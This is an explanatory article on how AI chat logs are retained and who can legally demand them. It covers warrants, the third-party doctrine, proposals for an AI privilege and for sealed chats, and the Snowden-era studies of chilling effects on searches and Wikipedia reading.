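# Chilling effects and legal exposure of personal conversations with AI assistants

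## What a chat with an AI assistant leaves behind and who can ask for it

People use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to ask questions in ordinary language and to talk about their health, politics, legal trouble and private lives. The company that runs an assistant, its provider, stores the user's prompts and the assistant's replies in a chat log. A conversation's legal exposure is the possibility that police, prosecutors, intelligence agencies or parties to a lawsuit will demand this record, which United States law allows under rules that differ considerably by type of demand. A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech, reading or inquiry because they fear a consequence such as surveillance or punishment. Legal exposure and chilling effects don't always occur together. A user may hold back from an assistant even if nobody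 will ever request the records, or confide in one whose provider is later ordered by a court to produce them.

### From the keyboard to the provider's servers

A truck driver who has had numb hands and blurred vision for a month might ask ChatGPT whether the cause could be multiple sclerosis, and add that their employer does not know.

One copy of that exchange may be on the driver's own computer. According to *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025), an investigator can recover the chat history, records of the user's interactions and system-level traces from a computer with the Windows app, even after deletion. The finding applies only to that app, and other versions behave differently. The Mac app, for instance, stores uploaded files in the cloud and not on the local disk, according to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*.

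The provider holds the copy that matters most legally. In end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the participants' devices hold the keys, so the company that carries the messages cannot read them. An AI assistant does not fit this model because the provider is usually one of the two participants. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) notes that encrypting a prompt on its way to OpenAI still leaves OpenAI with readable text that it could hand to law enforcement. Apple partly addresses this with Private Cloud Compute, which runs queries on Apple's servers without making the data broadly available to the company. ChatGPT would be harder to protect this way because features such as long-term memory depend on OpenAI's continued access to what users have written.

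AI companies also collect data beyond the text of a chat. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, the company collects the driver's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. It also records the time of each request, the browser and device, the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and the driver's general location. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists similar data for Gemini, and adds the model's intermediate "thinking steps" and material from connected apps, which can include emails and photos. Before storing location with a chat, Google broadens it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users.

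Some of the record of a chat is data that the user never typed and will never see. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Christakis, a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, compared the policies and interfaces of five chatbots. The paper lists, among the data that a chat generates, the flags and risk scores that automatic safety systems attach to it and the preferences that the provider infers about the user.

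Memory features can create another copy of what a user tells an assistant. ChatGPT may save details that could be useful in later conversations, such as the numbness. OpenAI stores these memories apart from the chat history, so deleting the original chat does not necessarily delete the memory made from it. To remove the information, the driver has to delete both, along with any file or connected app that contains it. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, according to its *Memory in ChatGPT*.

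### Deletion, temporary chats and human review

The next morning the driver deletes the chat. It disappears from the account at once, but according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, permanent deletion from the company's systems can take up to 30 days. OpenAI keeps the chat longer if security or legal obligations require it. Deletion also doesn't remove a chat that OpenAI has already de-identified, meaning it has removed the link to the account.

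Anthropic sets the same 30-day limit for clearing deleted Claude conversations from its storage, according to *How long do you store my data?*. Google, unlike both companies, sets an expiry date on chats that the user leaves alone. The terms for personal accounts compare as follows.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat the user leaves alone | Stays until the user deletes it | No fixed limit; "as long as reasonably necessary" | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
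| Chat the user deletes | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and de-identified data | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, disputes and policy violations | User can delete at any time, but chats that human reviewers have seen remain |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | 30 days | 72 hours |
| Longer periods | No stated limit for content banned under the usage policies | 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; 2 years for flagged chats and 7 years for their safety scores | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

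Claude's five-year retention period dates from 2025, when Anthropic asked existing users to decide by October 8 whether to let the company train models on their chats (Anthropic, 2025). It applies only to users who agree, and only to chats they start or resume afterwards. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models Anthropic has already trained.

Which provider's terms suit the driver best depends on whether the driver deletes chats. For someone who never deletes anything, Gemini keeps chats for the shortest time, because it is the only one of the three with a default expiry date. Someone who deletes promptly can expect the text to be gone from ChatGPT or Claude in about a month, unless an exception applies. Deletion is less certain with Gemini, because Google keeps chats that a human reviewer has read even after the user deletes them. Google disconnects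 these chats from the account before they reach its outside reviewers, but a message that mentions an employer, a route and a set of symptoms can still identify its writer.

Temporary chats reduce the record but do not eliminate it. In ChatGPT, they stay out of the user's history and model training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. They can also draw on existing memories unless the user chooses otherwise before the first message. Claude's incognito chats also stay out of history and training, and Anthropic keeps them for 30 days, but according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, they do not use Claude's existing memory. Google's 72-hour retention period is far shorter, but feedback can extend it. If a user has turned off Gemini's activity history and then submits feedback, Google also receives up to the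 last 24 hours of chats. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the conversations attached to it for up to three years.

People at the provider may read any of this. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to look at user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, and improve its models if the user has not opted out. Google has reviewers read what it calls "a subset of chats" to improve its services. Users can stop this by turning off the activity setting, but reviewers may still read their chats for safety. Both companies tell users not to enter sensitive information they would not want a reviewer to see, which is hard advice to follow for someone asking about symptoms. All five providers in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to have people read conversations.

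OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a separate safety review, in which automated systems scan content and behaviour for signs of policy violations or planned violence. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and decide whether to dismiss the case, ban the user or investigate further. The systems would be unlikely to flag a question about numb hands, but they might flag a despairing or angry message later in the same conversation.

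All of these retention periods come from the companies' own statements, and Christakis did not audit their systems. Legal duties also override them. OpenAI may keep data for as long as a lawful subpoena requires, and Axios reported that a federal court ordered the company in May 2025 to retain even temporary and deleted chats.

### Five routes to a chat

The driver's conversation can reach an outsider in five main ways.

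- Police can search the driver's phone or computer, without any help from the provider.
- Police, prosecutors or another government agency can serve a legal demand on the provider.
- An intelligence agency can use a directive, the instrument by which agencies have compelled American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.
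- A party to a civil lawsuit can demand the chat from the driver or send a request to the provider, and OpenAI (2026) undertakes to notify users before it discloses anything in such a case, "where legally possible and appropriate".
- The provider can go to the police on its own initiative, as OpenAI does when it judges that a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

Suppose the driver is later in a serious crash. Investigators and an injured motorist's lawyer both want to know whether the driver was aware of a medical problem. What each can get depends largely on the legal instrument they hold.

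A warrant is a judge's order authorizing a search. To get one, the police must show probable cause, meaning facts that give a reasonable basis to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A suspicion that truck drivers in general hide their illnesses would not be enough. The warrant must also name what the police may search. A subpoena is a demand for records or testimony. It is much easier to obtain because it usually requires neither probable cause nor a judge's prior approval. Government agencies and private litigants both use subpoenas.

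American practice also separates content from non-content data. Content means the prompts, the replies and any files. Non-content data describes the account and its use, such as the name, email address, payment details and IP addresses. Anthropic and OpenAI both use this division in their reports on government requests. Anthropic gives prompts and responses as examples of content, and OpenAI lists name, email address, payment information and transaction history as non-content.

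OpenAI's policy for government requests, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires American authorities to have a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent for non-content data, and a warrant or equivalent for content (OpenAI, 2025). The crash investigators could therefore use a subpoena to learn that the driver had an account and who paid for it, but they would have to persuade a judge before they could read the question about multiple sclerosis. In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose user data without legal process if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. How far the Constitution itself requires a warrant is disputed, because under the third-party doctrine the Fourth Amendment does not protect information from searches once a person has voluntarily given it to someone else.

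Non-content data can still be revealing. An IP address and a time can show that a person was at home at two in the morning, and a payment record can link a pseudonymous account to a real name. Some of the data an assistant produces is also hard to classify as content or non-content. A saved memory about numb hands looks like content because it repeats what the user said. A safety score is only a number attached to the chat, but a high score for self-harm reveals much of what the chat was about.

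### Access, belief and behaviour

Arguments about chilling effects often fail to distinguish between actual access, perceived access and changed behaviour. Actual access is what a government or litigant obtains or could obtain. Perceived access is what a person believes the government can see, whether or not it can. Changed behaviour is what the person then does differently.

Users can underestimate or overestimate how much access others have to their chats. The driver would underestimate it by assuming that a temporary chat vanishes when the window closes, because OpenAI may keep a copy for another month. Another user may overestimate it by believing that the police read every conversation about drugs, which is hard to reconcile with the 146 government requests for content that OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports for the first half of 2026. Users have little chance to correct such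 beliefs from experience. OpenAI tells users about a government demand before it complies, unless the law forbids it, and a nondisclosure order can delay that notice until after the disclosure.

Changes in behaviour are hard to interpret. A worried driver might drop the question, ask it vaguely on behalf of "a friend", switch to a temporary chat or go to a doctor instead. Dropping the question out of fear is clearly a chilling effect. Going to the doctor may leave the driver better off, but a count of health questions put to ChatGPT would fall equally in both cases. The source of the fear also matters, because a driver who keeps quiet in case the employer sees the screen has been chilled, but not by the government. Someone who decides against asking how to forge a medical certificate falls outside the definition, which covers only lawful inquiry.

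Christakis contends that uncertainty about confidentiality is harmful because it leads some users to censor themselves and others to disclose too much under false assumptions. The comparison of policies and interfaces is good evidence that the uncertainty exists, but it includes no observations of users, so the claim about their behaviour has to rest on other research.

Much of that research starts from June 2013, when newspapers began to publish classified documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk and obtaining foreigners' online communications from companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The programmes had already been running for years, so the news abruptly changed what many people believed about the agency's access while the access itself stayed much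 the same. Researchers could therefore compare what people searched for and read before and after the news.

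## Four views on government access to AI conversations

Those comparisons bear on a dispute older than AI assistants, over what the government should have to show before it reads the records that people leave with companies. There are four competing answers for chat logs. Civil liberties groups want to require a warrant for every chat. The US government and some scholars treat company records as ordinary evidence. Others propose a legal privilege for conversations that resemble a visit to a doctor or a lawyer. Still others want engineers to build assistants whose providers cannot read the chats. Some of the people discussed below hold more than one of these views.

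### A warrant for every chat

A month before the first Snowden stories appeared, Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, argued in *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013) that surveillance suppresses thought. In his account, people form opinions by reading, thinking and talking things over before they say anything in public. If they suspect that the state is watching them at that stage, they may avoid ideas that are new, controversial or deviant. Free speech then suffers too, because people don't voice ideas they never dared to explore. Richards calls the protection they need "intellectual privacy". His earlier paper, *Intellectual Privacy* (2008), derived it from freedom of thought and extended it to private spaces, the right to read and confidential communications. A private conversation with an AI assistant about religion or politics could fall under almost any of these.

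Richards describes a second harm, which concerns power. A government that knows people's secrets can blackmail them, discriminate against them, or prosecute a critic for an unrelated offence. These harms can occur even if nobody changes what they read or say, so a study that found no chilling effect would not refute this part of the argument.

Richards concludes that the government should need meaningful judicial process before it monitors the internet, and that courts should recognise surveillance as an injury people can sue over. He also treats surveillance by companies and by governments as one problem, because governments subpoena or buy company databases.

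The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes a similar case for chatbots. It argues that people tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, for example when they ask how to get abortion pills, stay safe at a protest or escape an abusive relationship. Without privacy protections, EFF says, fewer people would use chatbots to learn or seek help. The Fourth Amendment has protected the content of letters for over a century. EFF sees no reason to treat a prompt differently from a letter or an email, so it argues that the police should need a warrant.

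EFF also opposes most reverse warrants, because a warrant must specify what the police may search. A reverse warrant requires a provider to identify the users linked to a given place, search term or prompt. EFF wants AI companies to fight these bulk orders in court, warn users before complying with any demand, and regularly publish the number of demands they receive.

Some companies agree, at least about their own users' data. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Google argued that the third-party doctrine does not apply to user data it stores.

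EFF predicts a chilling effect but offers no observations of users to support the prediction. A warrant rule, whether set by the Constitution or by a company policy like OpenAI's, would reduce fear only among people who know about it and trust it. The main advantage of a constitutional rule is that it would last, since a company can rewrite its own policy.

### Records like any others

The US government's general position on company records rests on the third-party doctrine. The government relied on it in *Chatrie v. United States*, a robbery case in which police used Google location data to find a suspect. According to Reason (2026), the government said that Okello Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in data "which he voluntarily allowed Google to collect". The Supreme Court still held that obtaining the data was a search, according to Daily Journal's *US Supreme Court weighs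 geofence searches and the third-party doctrine*.

Orin Kerr, a law professor now at Stanford, had offered a fuller defence of the third-party doctrine in his 2009 paper *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine*. The paper begins with how police build a case. They usually start with little more than a suspicion. They can watch what happens in public without a warrant, and what they see may give them probable cause to search a home. This worked because most crimes used to have a public part. A robber had to go out into the street, and a drug buyer had to find a dealer.

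Telephones, banks and online services let an offender do from home the part of a crime that would otherwise happen in public. Kerr calls this a substitution effect, because a hidden transaction replaces an open one. His main example is *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the police suspected a man of robbing a woman and then harassing her by telephone. Without a telephone, he would have had to drive to her house to harass her, and an officer could have followed him. The police instead had the phone company record the numbers he dialled, and the Supreme Court held that this was not a search.

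In Kerr's account, the list of numbers takes the place of the drive. If the Fourth Amendment protected the list, the police would need probable cause to see it, which they often could not establish without the list itself. A careful criminal could then commit an entire crime under constitutional protection. The third-party doctrine prevents this by keeping the public part of the crime open to police observation, whatever technology the criminal uses. Kerr admits that the model is somewhat artificial, since there was never a world without third parties, and that the effect is harder to see with bank records than with telephone calls.

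Kerr also argues that the doctrine gives the police a clear rule. Courts ordinarily exclude evidence from an unlawful search, so officers need to know in advance what counts as one. They can usually tell where a piece of information is, but they cannot easily find out who first wrote it or whom that person trusted with it.

Critics object that the doctrine gives the government too much power. Kerr replies that they overlook other safeguards, including privileges, the First Amendment and the companies' own rights. Congress has also passed laws such as the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which sets out when a provider may or must disclose customers' stored communications. Kerr accepts that reasonable people can disagree about whether these safeguards are enough.

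The substitution argument does not extend to what people say to each other. Neighbours could see a visitor arrive at a house, but they could not hear the conversation inside. A telephone call hides contact that a visit would have revealed, but the conversation would have been private anyway. Kerr would therefore let the police collect the numbers without a warrant but keep the Fourth Amendment's protection for the contents of the call.

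Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, supported the government in *Chatrie* but took a similar view of stored files. He argued that people ordinarily keep Fourth Amendment rights in the emails and files they store with a provider, much as they do in the contents of a rented locker. These rights depend on control, and Chatrie probably had too little control over his location records because Google generated them and users could not add anything of their own.

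By that test, the prompts in a chat log look protected because the user writes them, while a safety score that the provider attaches to the chat looks unprotected. The replies are harder to place, since the provider's model writes them at the user's request. But Kerr's 2009 article also supports a less protective reading, because it says that the sender of a letter loses Fourth Amendment rights in it once it reaches the recipient. An AI company arguably receives a prompt as well as storing it, so protection may depend largely on which comparison a court prefers.

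The Local Government Legal Center (2026), a coalition of organisations representing American counties, cities and their lawyers, makes the practical case for access in another brief in *Chatrie*, arguing that company data solves crimes and exposes few people. The police had asked Google about phones within 150 metres of the robbery during one hour. Google provided 19 accounts without names and eventually identified three. The brief also describes the death of Pamela Morehouse in a hit-and-run in rural California in 2018. The case had been cold for several years when location data led officers to a driver who had lied to investigators. The coalition thinks Congress is better placed than the courts to decide whether such searches need further privacy rules.

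The coalition chose its examples to persuade, and the police used a warrant in all of them. The examples are good evidence that company data can solve crimes, but they do not show that the police need to get that data without a judge's approval. They are a stronger answer to EFF's opposition to reverse warrants, because the investigators had no suspect to name when they asked for the data.

Chat logs are already useful to the police too. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) lists arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism among the cases in which investigators have sought or used them.

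Defenders of access can also point out that courts have been reluctant to treat fear of surveillance as an injury. Richards acknowledges that American courts often dismiss challenges to surveillance programmes on the theory that surveillance alone does no harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the challengers claimed that the government was probably monitoring them, and the Supreme Court called this claim "too speculative".

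Kerr's disagreement with civil libertarians is partly about what the Fourth Amendment is for. Jim Harper, then at the libertarian Cato Institute, objected in the institute's *Kerr Defends Third-Party Doctrine* that the doctrine opens the logs of internet providers, search engines and payment systems to the government, and that these logs together record much of a person's life. Kerr's reply appears in Technology Liberation Front's *Orin Kerr Not an Empty Vessel and Not Responsive to My Point* (2008). Kerr treats the amendment as a set of rules for criminal investigations that must balance safety against liberty. In Kerr's description, Harper treats it as a way to secure a free society and assumes that other laws can protect safety. Evidence about chilling effects would matter to both, but probably more to Harper.

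### A privilege for some conversations

A warrant rule limits the police but doesn't protect someone whose spouse's lawyer asks for their chats in a divorce. A privilege could protect them, because it keeps certain confidential communications out of evidence in both civil and criminal cases.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, the month after a court ordered the company to keep even deleted chats. He returned to the subject in July on a podcast with the comedian Theo Von. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes Von as saying that some AI tools were frightening to use "because I don't know who's going to have it". Von was referring to the personal information he put in, and did not mention the government.

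Altman thinks the law should protect conversations with ChatGPT as it protects those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor, because people use it to discuss the same problems. In the remarks that Business Today's *Not covered under legal privilege* (2025) reproduces, he said that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. The law has no equivalent protection for these conversations. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the proposal, since courts order it to produce the chats.

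Ira Robbins, a law professor at American University, rejects the comparison. Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, finds four elements in the privileges that courts already recognise:

- a human relationship of trust
- a duty of confidentiality that someone can enforce against the recipient
- communication for a protected purpose, such as getting legal advice
- a public benefit large enough to justify the loss of evidence

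An AI assistant has no licence to lose and owes no professional duty, and people use the same chat for many purposes. Robbins notes that a calculator can do some of an accountant's work, but nobody proposes a calculator privilege. A broad AI privilege would also encourage people to pass incriminating material through a chatbot to hide it. Robbins prefers laws that limit what providers keep and how they use it, and that allow narrow, judge-supervised access in emergencies.

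The fourth element depends on how people behave. When the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy, it relied on a clinical consensus that treatment requires confidentiality, and on the fact that nearly every state already had such a rule. Robbins says that no comparable evidence exists for AI, and that people already share sensitive information with services that no privilege covers. If they would confide in ChatGPT anyway, a privilege would deprive the courts of evidence without making anyone more candid.

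In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (2026), Andrea Roth of Berkeley and Rebecca Wexler of Columbia take a position between Altman's and Robbins's, arguing that existing law already covers some chats. Attorney-client privilege can include a third person, such as an interpreter, whose help the client needs to get legal advice, even if the client, not the lawyer, chose that person. A client who uses a chatbot to organise the facts before meeting a lawyer might pass the same test. The work-product doctrine separately protects material prepared for a lawsuit, and the federal rules extend it to the parties as well as their lawyers. Roth and Wexler therefore think the judge in *United States v. Heppner* was wrong to reject a defendant's claims over his chats with Claude simply because neither the defendant nor Claude was a lawyer.

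Roth and Wexler are especially concerned about people who cannot get adequate legal help. Some public defenders have so many clients that they have risked jail for contempt rather than take more, and some defendants have no lawyer at all. If prosecutors could read how such a defendant prepared with a chatbot, they would learn a strategy they could not have obtained from a lawyer. Roth and Wexler would still let courts see many other chats, such as a suspect's questions about how to conceal a killing.

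They also describe a theory of privilege based on dignity rather than on changes in behaviour, under which someone in legal trouble deserves a safe space to talk to at least one person on their side. That justification is harder to apply to an assistant, which is not a person and whose provider may use the conversation for its own purposes.

Even a strong privilege would not stop the police from obtaining a chat. Roth and Wexler note that a valid warrant still allows police to seize privileged material, although the privilege can limit what they may then search. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* argues that it is hard to justify hiding a conversation from a court while the provider remains free to read it for training or advertising. A credible privilege might therefore have to bar the provider from reading the chats as well, by law or by design.

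### Chats the provider cannot read

Christakis, who compared the five chatbots, starts from the premise that users have weak protection now. American law treats a chat as an ordinary record. Its protection depends mostly on how long the provider chooses to keep it and on the user's own habits, and either can fail. The police, other government agencies, opponents in a lawsuit, or a thief who breaks into the provider's systems could obtain the same conversation. A warrant rule covers only the government's demands. If the provider cannot read the conversation, all of these parties will have difficulty getting it from the provider.

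Christakis therefore proposes a "Sealed Mode", a clearly labelled option for sensitive subjects, beginning with health and wellbeing. The provider would not train on these chats or use them for advertising. It would keep them only for a strictly limited time, separate them from the rest of the user's profile, minimise human review, and use encryption and related techniques to restrict its own staff's access. Christakis describes this as a move from privacy based on promises to privacy based on constraints. The proposal does not replace law, and Christakis also makes recommendations to courts, regulators and legislators.

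Several large companies have built products on the same principle, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute. In May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which, according to Christakis, the company cannot read a user's conversation with its AI.

Google's handling of location data shows how much such a design can change. In December 2023 the company announced it would move users' location histories from its servers to their own devices, in encrypted storage that Google could not open. Resch reports in *Beyond Geofence Warrants* that by July 2025 none of the old data remained on Google's servers. Google had been the main recipient of police demands for the locations of everyone near a crime scene, and the change effectively ended that role before the Supreme Court ruled on such demands in *Chatrie*.

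The main drawback is that a provider cannot intervene in a conversation it is unable to read. OpenAI's safety staff could not review a chat in which someone was planning violence, and the police could not get it from the company even with a judge's approval. Christakis acknowledges this and compares it to the long dispute over encrypted messaging.

Sealing a chat also has limits. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that the police or a litigant may still find a copy on the user's device. Text that leaves the sealed system for long-term memory, safety review or an outside tool may become readable again. A company could also weaken the design later, for business reasons or under government pressure, so users still have to place some trust in the provider.

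### The questions in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how many unsolved crimes a free society should accept, but much of it depends on four questions that evidence or legal analysis can help answer.

- Does perceived access change behaviour? EFF's prediction and Richards's argument about free thought both require people to avoid lawful subjects because they think the government may be watching. Richards's warning about blackmail does not, and nor does Christakis's concern about data breaches.
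- Does any such effect carry over to AI assistants? An assistant may make people more cautious than a search engine does, because they tell it more. It may also make them less cautious, because it answers like a confidant. If people confide regardless, the case for protection has to rest on what happens to them when others read their chats.
- What does the law already protect? EFF says that the Constitution already requires a warrant for chats, while the government's broad reading of the third-party doctrine would leave many company records outside the Fourth Amendment. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no federal court decision on whether the doctrine applies to chatbot histories. If a warrant is already necessary for content, the practical dispute narrows to non-content data, reverse warrants and civil lawsuits.
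- What would protection cost? A warrant requirement can slow an investigation or stop it at an early stage. A privilege can keep relevant evidence from a court even when a judge thinks it important. A sealed design can leave the provider unable to help a user in danger, and it may also mean giving up features such as long-term memory.

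## What people searched for and read after the Snowden disclosures

Nobody can directly count the searches people decide against, because those searches leave no record. The disclosures of June 2013 gave researchers an indirect test. If fear of surveillance keeps people away from a subject, traffic to that subject should have fallen when the news broke, while traffic to harmless subjects stayed the same. Researchers call this a natural experiment because an event outside their control changes one thing for many people at once, in this case their beliefs about who could see what they did online.

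Two studies found the predicted fall, one in Google searches and one in visits to Wikipedia. A third study, of Bing searches and privacy software, found a reaction that soon faded. The Wikipedia study later became evidence in a lawsuit, where a statistician working for the US government examined its data article by article.

### Changes in level and changes in slope

A simple comparison of average traffic before and after June 2013 can mislead, because traffic has its own trends. If a website loses readers every month, its average will be lower after any date, whatever happened on that date.

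An interrupted time series deals with this by fitting one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. The second line can start at a different height, which is a change in level, or climb at a different rate, which is a change in slope. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used this equation for Wikipedia:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × postslope + εₜ

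Yₜ is the number of views in month t. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly growth before the event. "Intervention" is 0 before the event and 1 after it, so β₂ measures the sudden jump or drop. "Postslope" is the number of months since the event, so β₃ measures the change in monthly growth. εₜ is the variation the two lines don't explain.

Suppose a group of articles starts at 1,000 views a month, and that figure rises by 10 every month. The news breaks in month 11, when the articles get 910 views instead of the 1,110 expected from the old trend. After that, monthly views fall by 5 every month. The change in level (β₂) is −200, and the change in slope (β₃) is −15, because growth has gone from +10 to −5. By month 20 the articles get 865 views, compared with 1,200 under the old trend. Of the 335 missing views, 200 come from the initial drop and 135 from the change in slope.

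Penney's data cover 32 months, and the trend from before the disclosures gives only a guess at what would have happened later without the news. Xie, Johnson and Gomez (2019), in *Detecting and Gauging Impact on Wikipedia Page Views*, warn that such guesses are reasonable over a week or so but become steadily less reliable, because holidays, seasons and unrelated news have more time to interfere.

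A difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in a comparison group, which the event should not affect, from the change in the group that it should affect. Suppose views of the sensitive articles above fell from 1,100 to 910 when the news broke, while views of a set of harmless articles fell from 1,000 to 940. The sensitive articles lost 190 views and the harmless ones lost 60, so the estimated effect of the news is a loss of 130 views. This works only if views of both groups would have changed by the same amount without the news, and the best available check is whether they did so beforehand.

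### Google searches in eleven countries

Alex Marthews, of the non-profit Digital Fourth, and Catherine Tucker, a professor at MIT, were the first to use June 2013 in this way. Their study, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, uses Google Trends, a public tool that shows how popular a search term is over time. It covered 282 search terms in eleven countries, according to the 2014 abstract on The Living Library. Many of the terms came from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. According to Priceonomics, the study also included about 50 relatively neutral terms.

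Independent raters scored each search term for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government and, separately, with a friend. The two scores help to identify what people were afraid of. Someone who stops searching for explosives is probably thinking of the authorities, while a person who stops looking up an embarrassing illness may just have realised that searches are less private than they seemed.

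Across the eleven countries, people searched less for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the government. The estimated fall ranges from about 4% to about 10% across versions of the paper. Penney's article cites 5% from the 2015 version, and Penney (2018), in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, gives 4% for the version published as a book chapter in 2017. Users abroad also cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts" or "gender reassignment", but Americans did not, so the American pattern fits fear of the government better than a general unease about privacy.

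These are small numbers, and some people who shared the study exaggerated them. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) quotes the claim that Americans had "stopped searching on forbidden words" and calls it "a wild exaggeration", but accepts that there was a small but definite change. Even a small change is somewhat surprising at the scale of whole countries. One reason to expect no change, which Tucker gave in a note published in Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014), is that the revelations might not have interested many people.

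Google Trends is a coarse measure, as Penney points out. It uses a portion of searches, divides the count for a term by all searches in that place and period, and rescales the result from 0 to 100. The index can therefore fall even when nobody is avoiding the term. If 50 of every 1,000 searches concern a sensitive term, and the total grows to 1,100 with no change in those 50, the term's share drops by about 9%. Total search volume was growing at the time. The neutral terms guard against this error only if growth would have diluted their share at the same rate.

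Penney adds that the Google data stop in mid-December 2013, that the study had no true control group, and that worried users may have searched for the same words on another search engine. Switching search engines would still be a reaction to surveillance, but those users would have learned just as much.

### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

Penney's own study used actual page counts over a longer period. It took the keywords in the terrorism section of the same Homeland Security list. Forty-eight of these had a usable match on English Wikipedia, and readers opened those articles about 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney used the list as a convenient way to choose subjects that an official might plausibly find suspicious, and did not assume that anyone knew about it.

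The 48 topics include "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "ammonium nitrate", a chemical used in explosives, but also Pakistan, Nigeria, pirates and recruitment. To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney had 415 people rate them from 1 to 5 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The average score was 1.95 for the chance of getting into trouble with the government, and 2.62 for the chance of avoiding the topic if the government were known to be monitoring. Penney treats the second score as a warning sign, but it is below the scale's midpoint of 3. Only seven topics scored above 3 for avoidance, and all seven concern weapons, explosives or attacks.

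In the simplest comparison, the articles' average monthly views were about 19% lower after the news than before it. The regression estimated an immediate drop of 995,085 views, more than 30% of the total for May 2013. *Chilling Effects* (2016), from Citizen Lab, the research centre where Penney was a fellow, reported the drop as "nearly 30 percent".

The "Hamas" article distorted that estimate. Its views reached 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting, compared with roughly 72,000 in an ordinary month. The immediate drop in views for the other 47 articles was just under 25%.

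Penney then narrowed the list to the 30 most sensitive articles and compared them with groups of articles that surveillance should not have affected. One group covered domestic security bodies such as the Coast Guard, and another covered infrastructure, with articles such as "Bridge" and "Airport". The last column of the table combines the slope before June 2013 with the estimated change in slope.

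| Articles | Immediate change in views, June 2013 | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | −995,085 (over 30%) | +47,038 | +11,521 |
| 47, without "Hamas" | −693,617 (just under 25%) | +41,421 | −26,092 |
| 30 most sensitive | −225,867 (26%) | +26,130 | −12,030 |
| 23 on domestic security | −90,921 (19%) | +3,090 | −3,932 |
| 34 on infrastructure | −12,721 (2%) | −11,080 | −8,648 |
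| All of English Wikipedia | −1.5 billion (15%) | +114 million | +67 million |

A further group of the 26 most popular articles, including "Breaking Bad" and "World War II", showed no significant change.

Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% in the same month (bottom row of the table), and fear of the National Security Agency is unlikely to explain a decline that extends to unrelated topics such as television. Penney accepts that this background decline could account for part of the result. Subtracting it leaves a drop of about 10% for the 47 articles, which is a fairer estimate of the possible chilling effect than 30%.

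The domestic security articles are a problem for the study. Penney describes their 19% drop as statistically insignificant, but the appendix gives a p-value of 0.010, meaning that so large a change would occur only about once in a hundred times if nothing had really happened. The results support the study better after a correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, which can make a short series look more informative than it is. The security articles' drop then shrinks to 7% and is no longer significant, while the 30 terrorism articles still show a drop of 25%. The gap between the two groups is therefore 7 percentage points before the correction and 18 after it.

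The choice of comparison articles also leaves some room for doubt. Penney left out the article on the National Security Operations Center because the center is part of the NSA, which was in the news, but kept the articles on the CIA and on espionage. A spying scandal could well have attracted readers to both, which would make the comparison group look steadier than it was.

Xie and colleagues classify Penney's study as a difference-in-differences design, but Penney fitted a separate model to each group and compared the results by eye and by statistical significance. That gives no direct measure of how uncertain the difference is. Xie and colleagues recommend a model that includes the comparison series. They tested one on a new preview feature that experiments had indicated would reduce page views by 3.0% on German Wikipedia and 4.7% on English Wikipedia, and the model successfully estimated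 the effect. Such methods should therefore be able to estimate an effect of 10%, given good comparison series.

### Whether the fall began in June

Penney submitted the findings as evidence in *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA*, a challenge to the agency's internet surveillance. The Department of Justice hired Alan Salzberg, a statistical consultant, to review them. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he concluded that the method was "deeply flawed". The two experts worked for opposing sides; Penney was unpaid, while Salzberg's company charged $560 an hour.

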